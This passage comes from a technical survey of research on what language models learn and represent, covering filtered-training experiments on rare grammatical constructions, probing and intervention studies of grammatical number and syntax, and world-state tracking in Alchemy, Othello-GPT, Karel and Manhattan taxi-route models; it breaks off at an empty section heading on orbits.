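Test sentences can be new but still similar to the training text. A stronger test is to remove every example of a construction from the training text, train the model, and then check whether it accepts sentences that use the construction.

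Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. They trained 12-layer transformers on a 100-million-word English corpus in which they had found only 2,448 such phrases. A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four altered versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". To correct for word frequency, they scored each phrase as

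score = (1/number of tokens) × log [p(phrase | preceding words) / p(phrase under a unigram model)]

Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70% of the items. Models trained with all 2,448 phrases removed still passed 47%, while bigram and 4-gram models trained on the whole corpus passed none. The 47% is well above chance, since a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give a lower figure for chance, 6.25%, because they treat the four comparisons as independent coin tosses.

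Their search might have missed a few examples, so they also replaced 300 of the phrases with an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days", to test how much a few examples matter. This hardly changed how well the models did on either the ungrammatical order or the correct one, so a few missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the sentences that had taught the models the construction. Removing phrases such as "a few days", or sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", from the training text lowered the models' ratings of the construction more than removing a larger amount of random text did. Both kinds of example treat a plural quantity as a single unit. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction. Altering the text so that numbers were as common as adjectives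 after "a" or "an" also lowered the ratings, but it did so in 4-gram models too, so that effect may reflect only local word statistics.

To apply the same method to agreement, researchers remove a particular structure from the training text, since nearly every English text contains subjects and verbs. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing every sentence where a prepositional phrase modifies the subject. A model trained on the rest has never seen anything like "The keys to the cabinet are". Across a range of constructions, such filtering had little effect on the models' grammatical judgments.

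The models must then have learned from other sentences. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out a training sentence without training a new model:

change in test loss without sentence i ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

The test loss is low when the model clearly prefers the grammatical sentence in each minimal pair. N is the number of training sentences, gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on sentence i, and q is the gradient of the test loss. H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A training sentence has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that strengthens the model's preference for the grammatical sentences.

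For each of 15 grammatical phenomena in English, Dai and colleagues took the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. Since the formula for influence is only approximate for neural networks, they also removed these sentences and trained new 67-million-parameter models. Accuracy on that phenomenon fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Accuracy on the other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences were useful mainly for the phenomenon they were chosen for.

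One of the 15 was agreement across a phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Sentences with this structure made up 18% of the corpus and 34% of the most influential sentences, so most of the influential sentences had other structures. The three kinds of agreement in the study shared more of their influential sentences with each other than with most other phenomena. Some of the "indirect" evidence was still similar to the structure being tested. For agreement between "these" or "those" and a noun, the filter removed only nouns on the test's word list, so "those products" remained.

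Other results show limits to what models can infer. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) added sentences with invented words to the training text. Models learned from sentences where the new word came right before "loves herself", but not from indirect examples where "helping the child" came between them.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier studies. At the two largest sizes, removing a phenomenon from the training data lowered accuracy on it to about chance or below for three of the four phenomena tested. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy at the largest size fell from 86% to 54%. These results come from one training run at each size and don't include subject–verb agreement. Sindlinger and colleagues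 also deliberately chose phenomena that depend on a few particular words or on rare sentence types, and other sentences probably help models less in learning these.

Learning a language also means learning which plausible forms are wrong. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) observes that most studies using filtered text have examined what helps a model extend a pattern, and few have examined what stops it from extending one too far.

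### Changing the number inside the model

None of these experiments directly shows that a model uses the grammatical number it encodes, and Wei and colleagues' probes give a reason to doubt that it does. Researchers can test this by erasing the information and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed such a test for BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They first train a linear probe for a property. Its weights define a direction w in the space of hidden states, and if w has length 1, subtracting the part of each hidden state h that lies along it gives

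new h = h − (h · w)w

The property can no longer be recovered from the new states with that probe, but another linear probe might recover it from a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the two steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then makes its predictions from the altered states. Removing any information might damage these predictions, so they compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions.

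In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Karim Lasri and colleagues erased a linear encoding of number from BERT's hidden states. This made BERT worse at matching verbs to their subjects in number, so it seems to use this information. The researchers also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and identified the layers where number information passes from the subject's position to the verb's. However, erasure can also remove other information that lies along the same directions, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model would choose the opposite verb form if the encoded number were reversed.

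Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà tested that in 2024 with Gemma 2B, a left-to-right model from Google. They found that one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, was mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the last position before the verb. A small set of neurons in later layers then used it to favour a singular or plural verb. Using English sentences, they identified a direction in the hidden states that corresponded to this signal. Graichen and colleagues report that shifting the hidden states for Spanish sentences along that direction flipped the number of the predicted verb. English word sequences can't explain a change in Spanish verbs, so the model must use a representation of number that the two languages share.

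In 2025, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared representations in more languages and for more properties, including gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state with a few features from a large learned set. Many features responded to the same grammatical property in several languages. Removing only these shared features reduced the accuracy of probes for the property to near chance across languages. Changing the features during translation also changed the grammar of the output as intended, which is stronger evidence that the models use them.

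Such experiments are still uncommon, and only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' 2026 review used interventions. Interventions also don't rule out the frequency effects that Wei and colleagues found, since a signal for grammatical number can raise the probability of "are" and still leave it below that of a much more common verb form.

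## Probe accuracy compared with grammatical performance in 32 models

If language models use the parse trees that probes recover from their hidden states, we might expect models whose trees are easier to recover to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this relation in 32 models and found almost no sign of it. What we can conclude from their result depends on the grammar test, the probes and the statistics.

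### BLiMP

The grammar test was *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. The table shows seven of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | People |
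|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
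| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 sets | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The last column shows how often individual people chose the intended sentence. The majority of a group of 20 chose it 96.4% of the time. The 5-gram model used counts from 3.1 billion tokens but beat guessing by only 11 points, so stored word sequences help little on BLiMP.

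*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences are implausible, but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the grammatical contrast still explains any difference in probability. They also warn against reading too much into a good score on one set. A model with a general rule about gaps would handle both missing and unwanted gaps, but their models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap it needed and failed when it had a gap it shouldn't have, like the missing object in "Brett knew that many waiters find".

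### Three syntax probes and a control

The 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one read from left to right, seven are masked or similar models, and four are T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder. Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes on parsed English news sentences:

- Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts how many links separate two words in the parse tree.
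- An orthogonal version of it, which may only rotate the hidden states and then stretch or shrink each dimension.
- A head-word probe, which picks out the word that each word depends on, and so also recovers the direction of the links.

For each probe, they chose the layer where it did best on news text, then applied the probe to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. A model's probe score is the share of links the probe got right.

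Probe scores and BLiMP scores could be related for reasons other than syntax, since a model with more informative hidden states might do better on both. The researchers therefore trained a control probe on a task that doesn't involve syntax, which was to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. To check that the control probe ignored context, the researchers collected ten varied sentences for each of 500 words. Each word's hidden states differed between sentences but became nearly identical after the probe transformed them.

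### Regressions across the models

Each model supplied one data point for the regression

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

A second version added a term for the control probe's score. The slope β₁ is the expected gain in BLiMP accuracy for each extra point of probe accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a relation at least this strong if none existed, and for the single phenomena it includes a correction for testing 13 of them. (The researchers split one of the original 12 groups in two.)

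| Probe | All of BLiMP: slope (p) | Anaphor agreement: slope (p) | Subject–verb agreement: slope (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.17 (0.02) | −0.11 (1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.002) | −0.12 (1.0) |
| Head word | 0.00 (1.0) | 0.10 (1.0) | −0.21 (1.0) |

None of the syntax probes' scores were significantly related to accuracy on the whole benchmark. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, after adjustment for chance. Even for subject–verb agreement, which should depend on syntax, the slopes were slightly negative.

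Anaphor agreement was the only phenomenon for which syntax probe accuracy was significantly related to grammatical performance, and Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result. The relation remained when they added the control probe to the regression. But the control probe, which does not measure syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" about equally well (p = 0.009). One version of the control probe also had a weak but significant relation with accuracy on the whole benchmark, which no syntax probe had. If a probe unrelated to syntax can predict accuracy on one of 13 phenomena by chance, a syntax probe can too. GPT-2 gets 99.6% of the anaphor pairs right, so the relation may also depend on a few weaker models.

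### Sentences and single links

A probe's average accuracy over a whole tree might hide whether it finds the one link that matters for grammaticality. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model only needs to connect "aggravate" to "prints". Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on gaps, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same sentences where the model preferred the correct sentence in the pair. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time in most models.

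That is about what unrelated outcomes would produce, but the match rate might not be much higher even if the outcomes were closely related. For example, if a model gets 90% of the pairs right and the probe finds 50% of the links, the outcomes would match 50% of the time if they were unrelated and at most 60% of the time if they were related. The probe's errors may also contribute, since another noun always separates the subject from its verb in these sentences, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes often miss such longer links.

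Comparing sentences within each model avoids the problem of unequal success rates. For each BLiMP set, the researchers tested whether the probe recovered more of the tree in sentences from pairs the model got right than from pairs it got wrong. Only eight of the 67 sets showed such a difference in at least five of the 32 models.

### What a missing correlation can mean

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes does not predict performance on grammar tests at all. For the structural probe, the data support only a weaker conclusion. The correlation between its accuracy and performance on the whole benchmark is about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. A study of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, or about 0.6 for a single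 phenomenon after the correction. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less information than 32 unrelated models would. The head-word result is more informative because its interval excludes correlations above about 0.35.

A relation between probe accuracy and grammatical performance is harder to detect when models perform similarly. Warstadt and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and found almost identical BLiMP scores. All four are among the 32 models, but they provide little variation in performance for probe accuracy to explain.

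The result also doesn't show that the models lack syntax or don't use it. Even if every model encoded the link between subject and verb well enough to choose the right verb form, the models could still differ in how well a probe recovers the other links, with no effect on agreement. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the models to test whether they use what they encode. Interventions on grammatical number have changed the verbs that models predict. Interventions based on syntactic probes have had more mixed results. Mycal Tucker and colleagues found in 2021 that these could change a model's output as expected, but not reliably across models and probes.

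The study does undermine the use of parse-tree scores to rank models by their grammar. Someone comparing how well two models handle agreement should test agreement directly.

### Encoded but not used

Later studies suggest that the mismatch may arise partly because information in the hidden states doesn't always reach the output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured both the hidden states and the output on the same sentences. The test had 48 items in English, Chinese and German, and seven models had to choose which of two people would do something. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets only the first kind right.

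The largest model, Qwen3-14B, answered 96% of the "told" items correctly in one task format but only 58% of the "promised" items. A linear probe on its hidden states got all of them right. In all seven models, the probe scored higher than the model's own answers.

Part of that advantage comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues compared a model's average accuracy across two answer formats with the accuracy of its best probe, chosen from all layers and five combinations of words. If 100 people each answered 48 two-way questions by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 68% right on average. The probe scores of 60% to 67% for three of the models are therefore weak evidence, but the scores of 94% and 100% for two of the Qwen models are too high to explain this way.

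Two other studies used much larger tests and probed for grammaticality itself instead of parse trees. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe was trained to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the end of the sentence. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe chose the grammatical sentence in 80–88% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75–80% for the models' own probabilities (averaged per token). The two scores correlated only weakly across sentences, at 0.23 to 0.31. On subject-verb agreement, the probe did at least as well as probability in every model, but on ellipsis it did worse in all six.

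Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. It consists of one direction in the space of hidden states:

θ = (average state of grammatical sentences) − (average state of ungrammatical sentences)

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its hidden state, minus the average hidden state, points the same way as the direction θ. The researchers computed θ from example sentences in linguistics publications and tested the probe on BLiMP's sets of sentence pairs. It detected the contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 13% of the sets for the smallest model (14 million parameters) and in 94% for Qwen3-14B. Probability separated the pairs better than the probe in small models, but the probe did better by up to seven points in some of the larger ones.

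To test whether such a probe only detects improbable sentences, Li and Kim recomputed θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so probability explains little of the result.

A probe's accuracy at recovering parse trees is of little use for predicting a model's grammar scores, but a probe for grammaticality can identify the grammatical sentence more often than comparing the model's own probabilities does. Li and Kim note that nobody has yet shown whether the grammaticality signal comes from anything like a parse tree.

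### The wider literature

The review by Graichen and colleagues of 337 articles published up to July 2025 shows the same mismatch on a larger scale. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate hardly varied across phenomena. The average reported BLiMP score was 72%, over models of very different sizes. Scores varied by phenomenon, with medians above 85% for each kind of agreement and below 75% where syntax interacts with meaning, as with quantifiers, negative polarity items and the choice between "him" and "himself". Results from other tests, covering 113 languages, mostly fit this pattern, although pronouns and reflexives were not clearly harder than average in those tests.

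Graichen and colleagues take the contrast as further support for the idea that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses syntax. Their evidence is indirect. They sorted probing studies into successes, mixed results and failures, and these broad categories could hide differences between phenomena. Most probing studies also concern parse trees and parts of speech, so few cover the phenomena that models handle poorly.

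The 85% probably overestimates how often probes find syntax, because researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure. It also counts what each study reported, whatever baseline the study used. Publication bias is less likely to explain the BLiMP results, where all but eight of 368 scores on single phenomena were above the baseline. The review also found that models that do well on one phenomenon tend to do well on the others. Models therefore seem to differ in general grammatical ability, which makes it more surprising that no parse-tree probe's accuracy clearly tracked it.

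Purely observational methods account for 81% of the work reviewed, which covers a narrow range of models and languages. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. This matters because masked models such as BERT scored about nine points higher on BLiMP than left-to-right models trained on the same amount of text, and nearly all current text generators are left-to-right. Agarwal and colleagues tested a broader range of models, but only on English, which was also the only language tested in 69% of the articles in the review. In the results from other languages, accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points with each step up a scale of how much digital text and software a language has, so scores for English are probably higher than those for most languages.

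## Tracking the state of a described situation

Readers follow a text's grammar and also the situation it describes. Suppose a chest holds only a key. After "You pick up the key", a reader infers that the chest is empty. Testing whether language models encode such facts is hard with ordinary text, because nobody has recorded the full situation after each sentence. Most experiments therefore use small artificial worlds, where researchers can compute the situation exactly.

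### Meaning within a sentence

Research on meaning began with single sentences in natural text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on BERT for eight kinds of label, including semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, and coreference, which links expressions that refer to the same thing. To find where BERT encodes each kind, they added its layers to the probe one at a time and measured how much each layer improved the score. They also let a probe weight all the layers at once. By both measures, parts of speech had the lowest average layer, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing systems ran these steps in the same order.

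The order is less neat than the averages suggest. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were almost even across BERT-large's 24 layers, so their average would fall near layer 12 whether or not that layer was especially important to the task. The order also varied between sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then relabelled it as a team only after identifying it as the object of "smoked". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) also objects that such complex probes may learn the task themselves.

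Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, only partly confirmed the order in DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters. Meaning became prominent later than syntax, but syntax did not fade. The researchers used about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words, written by other language models. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "A clever fox hid behind a bush" is a twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". The researchers checked whether sentences with similar hidden states had partners that were also similar to each other. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1, syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of their last six tokens were joined in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high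 in the middle ones.

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to remove syntax and meaning from the hidden states separately. They averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same parts of speech to get a syntax vector, in which differences of meaning should roughly cancel out. They averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along one of these vectors, as Elazar and colleagues did in amnesic probing. Removing the syntax vector lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%, while removing the meaning vector left it at 85%. After they removed the meaning vector, a sentence's paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 66% of the time, down from 85%.

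The two kinds of information are therefore partly separate. But translations of a sentence also share its topic, so the meaning vector may record that a sentence is about dogs, cats and chasing without recording which animal chased which. Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether the model uses either vector when it generates text.

### Liquids in beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied whether language models track the situation that a series of sentences describes. They used BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), each of which has an encoder that reads a text in both directions and a decoder that writes a continuation. Both models were pre-trained on ordinary English text, then fine-tuned to predict the next step in Alchemy, a collection of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing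 coloured liquids. Each text lists the contents of the beakers only at the start, even though the instructions change them.

An invented text in this format might read: "The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red, the third beaker has 1 blue. Drain 2 from the first beaker." The first beaker is now empty. To find out whether the encoder has registered this, the probe averages the hidden states at "The first beaker has 2 green" into one vector, h. These states can contain information from the later instruction because the encoder reads in both directions. Each possible description of the beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green" or "the first beaker is empty", also goes through the encoder and gives a vector e. The probe chooses the description with the highest

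score = e · (Wh + b)

where W and b are learned weights. If the hidden states recorded only the words at their own positions, the probe would have no reason to choose "empty".

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on TextWorld, which generates text adventure games with rooms, chests and keys. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the probe's output was entirely correct for one beaker or object, and for the whole situation.

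| Source of the prediction | One beaker | All beakers | One game object | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pre-trained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pre-trained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random parameters | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
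| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

For single beakers, the probe is only about 12 points more accurate than assuming that nothing changed, because most beakers don't change. The beakers that did change are more informative, since that assumption is wrong about all of them. BART's probe was right about 55% of them. Part of this success may come from a crude rule of predicting "empty" whenever an instruction mentions a beaker, which would often be right. When the probe was wrong, it predicted "empty" 63% of the time.

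Most of what the probe recovered seems to have come from pre-training on natural text, even though the test is artificial. On single beakers, T5 did almost as well without fine-tuning as with it, while a model trained only on Alchemy did no better than one with random parameters.

To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states. In the example, they would encode the list of beakers twice, once followed by "Drain 2 from the first beaker" and once followed by "Drain 3 from the second beaker". They would then replace the first version's hidden states at "the second beaker has 3 red" with those from the second version. No text produces this mixture, but it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, so a sensible next instruction would not involve either beaker.

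| Hidden states given to the decoder | BART: avoids both beakers (%) | T5: avoids both beakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Second beaker drained | 16.1 | 29.1 |
| Mixture | 57.7 | 75.4 |

This is good evidence that the decoder uses information about a beaker's state, stored at the words that introduced the beaker. However, the experiment used computer-generated instructions and tested only whether a beaker was empty. Replacing whole hidden states also changes more than the information the probe detects.

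### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, from scratch using only moves from the board game Othello, whereas the training text for BART and T5 had included a great deal about containers and liquids. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Each of the 60 possible moves was one token, such as "C4". Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal play. It received no information about the rules or the layout of the board.

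Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% on a network with random parameters, so the probe couldn't work out the board from the moves by itself. A linear probe on the trained network misclassified more than 20%.

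*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the earlier linear probe had failed because it labelled discs by colour. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move, and a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights each time. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. When a probe fails, the model may still encode the information in a form that the researcher did not test for.

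Both groups also edited the board inside the network. Kenneth Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states in small steps until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, so the network wasn't recalling similar games. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction:

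new h = h + α × (direction for "mine")

These are among the clearest demonstrations that training on next-token prediction can lead a network to encode and use the state that a sequence describes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models of several architectures that they trained on Othello, including T5 and Qwen2.5.

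But Othello-GPT's representation of the board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move when the board is nearly full, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves.

### Programs and what a probe can compute

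A computer program also has a state that changes with each instruction. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which programs move a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs made up of five instructions. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after the program ran. The text never showed the states in between. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

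As the model wrote each program, probes used its hidden states to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether an obstacle blocked it. A probe could succeed even if the hidden states held only a list of the instructions so far, by learning to run those instructions itself. Control tasks with random labels can't rule this out, because random labels destroy the structure that such a probe would use.

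Jin and Rinard therefore kept the hidden states and changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped the meanings of "turnRight" and "turnLeft". The other gave every instruction a new meaning, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward. They reran the programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. If the hidden states contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the original ones. The scores below combine the accuracies for the three properties, in per cent.

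| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest with the original meanings, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the model itself represents the program's states. But the largest probe scored 76.1% even when every instruction had the wrong meaning, so most of its 82.3% with the original meanings could come from the probe itself. The third column is also an unfair comparison, because changing the meanings increases the number of instructions that turn the robot from two of five to four, which makes the robot's direction harder to follow.

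Swapping left and right is a better control because it only mirrors the robot's path, but the difference with this swap is just 2 to 6 points. Even that difference could come from the model copying information into its hidden states from the text before each program, which shows where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Such copying would help only the original probe. Jin and Rinard did not edit the hidden states to test whether the model uses them, so their evidence is weaker than that from Othello.

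### Whether form can teach meaning

The beaker and Karel experiments were both partly replies to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. These intents usually concern something outside language. Ordinary training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so a model never sees examples of the relation it would have to learn.

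Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which and begins to answer one islander in place of the other. Its replies work for small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it can't connect the words to bears or sticks. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the argument, traces the debate to a 2018 discussion on Twitter.

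Current language models can easily give advice about bears, which counts against the idea that a system trained on form will fail such a test. But these models have read far more than two islanders' messages, including plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller could also reply that good answers don't show that a model understands them.

Belinda Li and colleagues claim only that their models learned meaning in a narrow sense. The hidden states represent objects and their properties, and they change as the text describes new events. This is evidence against the view that models learn only which words occur together. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition, because researchers supplied the link between a hidden state and the contents of a beaker when they labelled the probe's training data. A model could track the beakers in a text perfectly without connecting the word "beaker"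 to real beakers.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on what counts as meaning. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning lies mainly in its role in inferences, such as the inference that a drained beaker is empty and that nobody can pour from it. On that view, the experiments show that models can learn part of meaning from text. If meaning requires a link to things outside language, no probe of a text-only model can show whether it has learned meaning.

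Programs allow a more direct check. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn what programs mean from code paired with tests, but only if its developers had given it the ability to interpret the tests. The grids in Karel work much like such tests, and Jin and Rinard's transformer learned to use them without being built to do so. However, William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that the meaning of some programs can't be learned from text. Jin and Rinard reply that the proof relies on strong assumptions that don't hold for Karel.

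### A map of Manhattan

The results from Othello led many researchers to say that language models learn "world models". The term could mean only that some facts about a situation can be recovered from a model, or that the model has a coherent picture of how the world works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the stronger claim.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a simple game to show why predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

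The main experiment used transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly altered shortest routes and some from random walks. All the models almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their hidden states.

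Vafa and colleagues then used two tests of coherence. Both count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01. For compression, they took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. For distinction, they took two routes that led to different states and found the shortest continuations that were legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allowed after the first route but not the second.

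| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Low recall is unsurprising in the first two rows, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes would reject many legal turns that lead out of the way. That explanation does not apply to the compression score of the model trained on random walks. In half of the cases, this model allowed different continuations depending on the route taken to the same place, even though a probe could identify the place 99% of the time.

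The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from this model's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they added random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the flaws in the first map.

An incoherent map also made navigation less reliable when the model was forced off its route. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without detours, but only 69% when 1% of its turns were replaced with random legal ones. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% when half of its turns were replaced. Varied training data seems to have helped in Othello too, where the network trained on random games did well on both coherence tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

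### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

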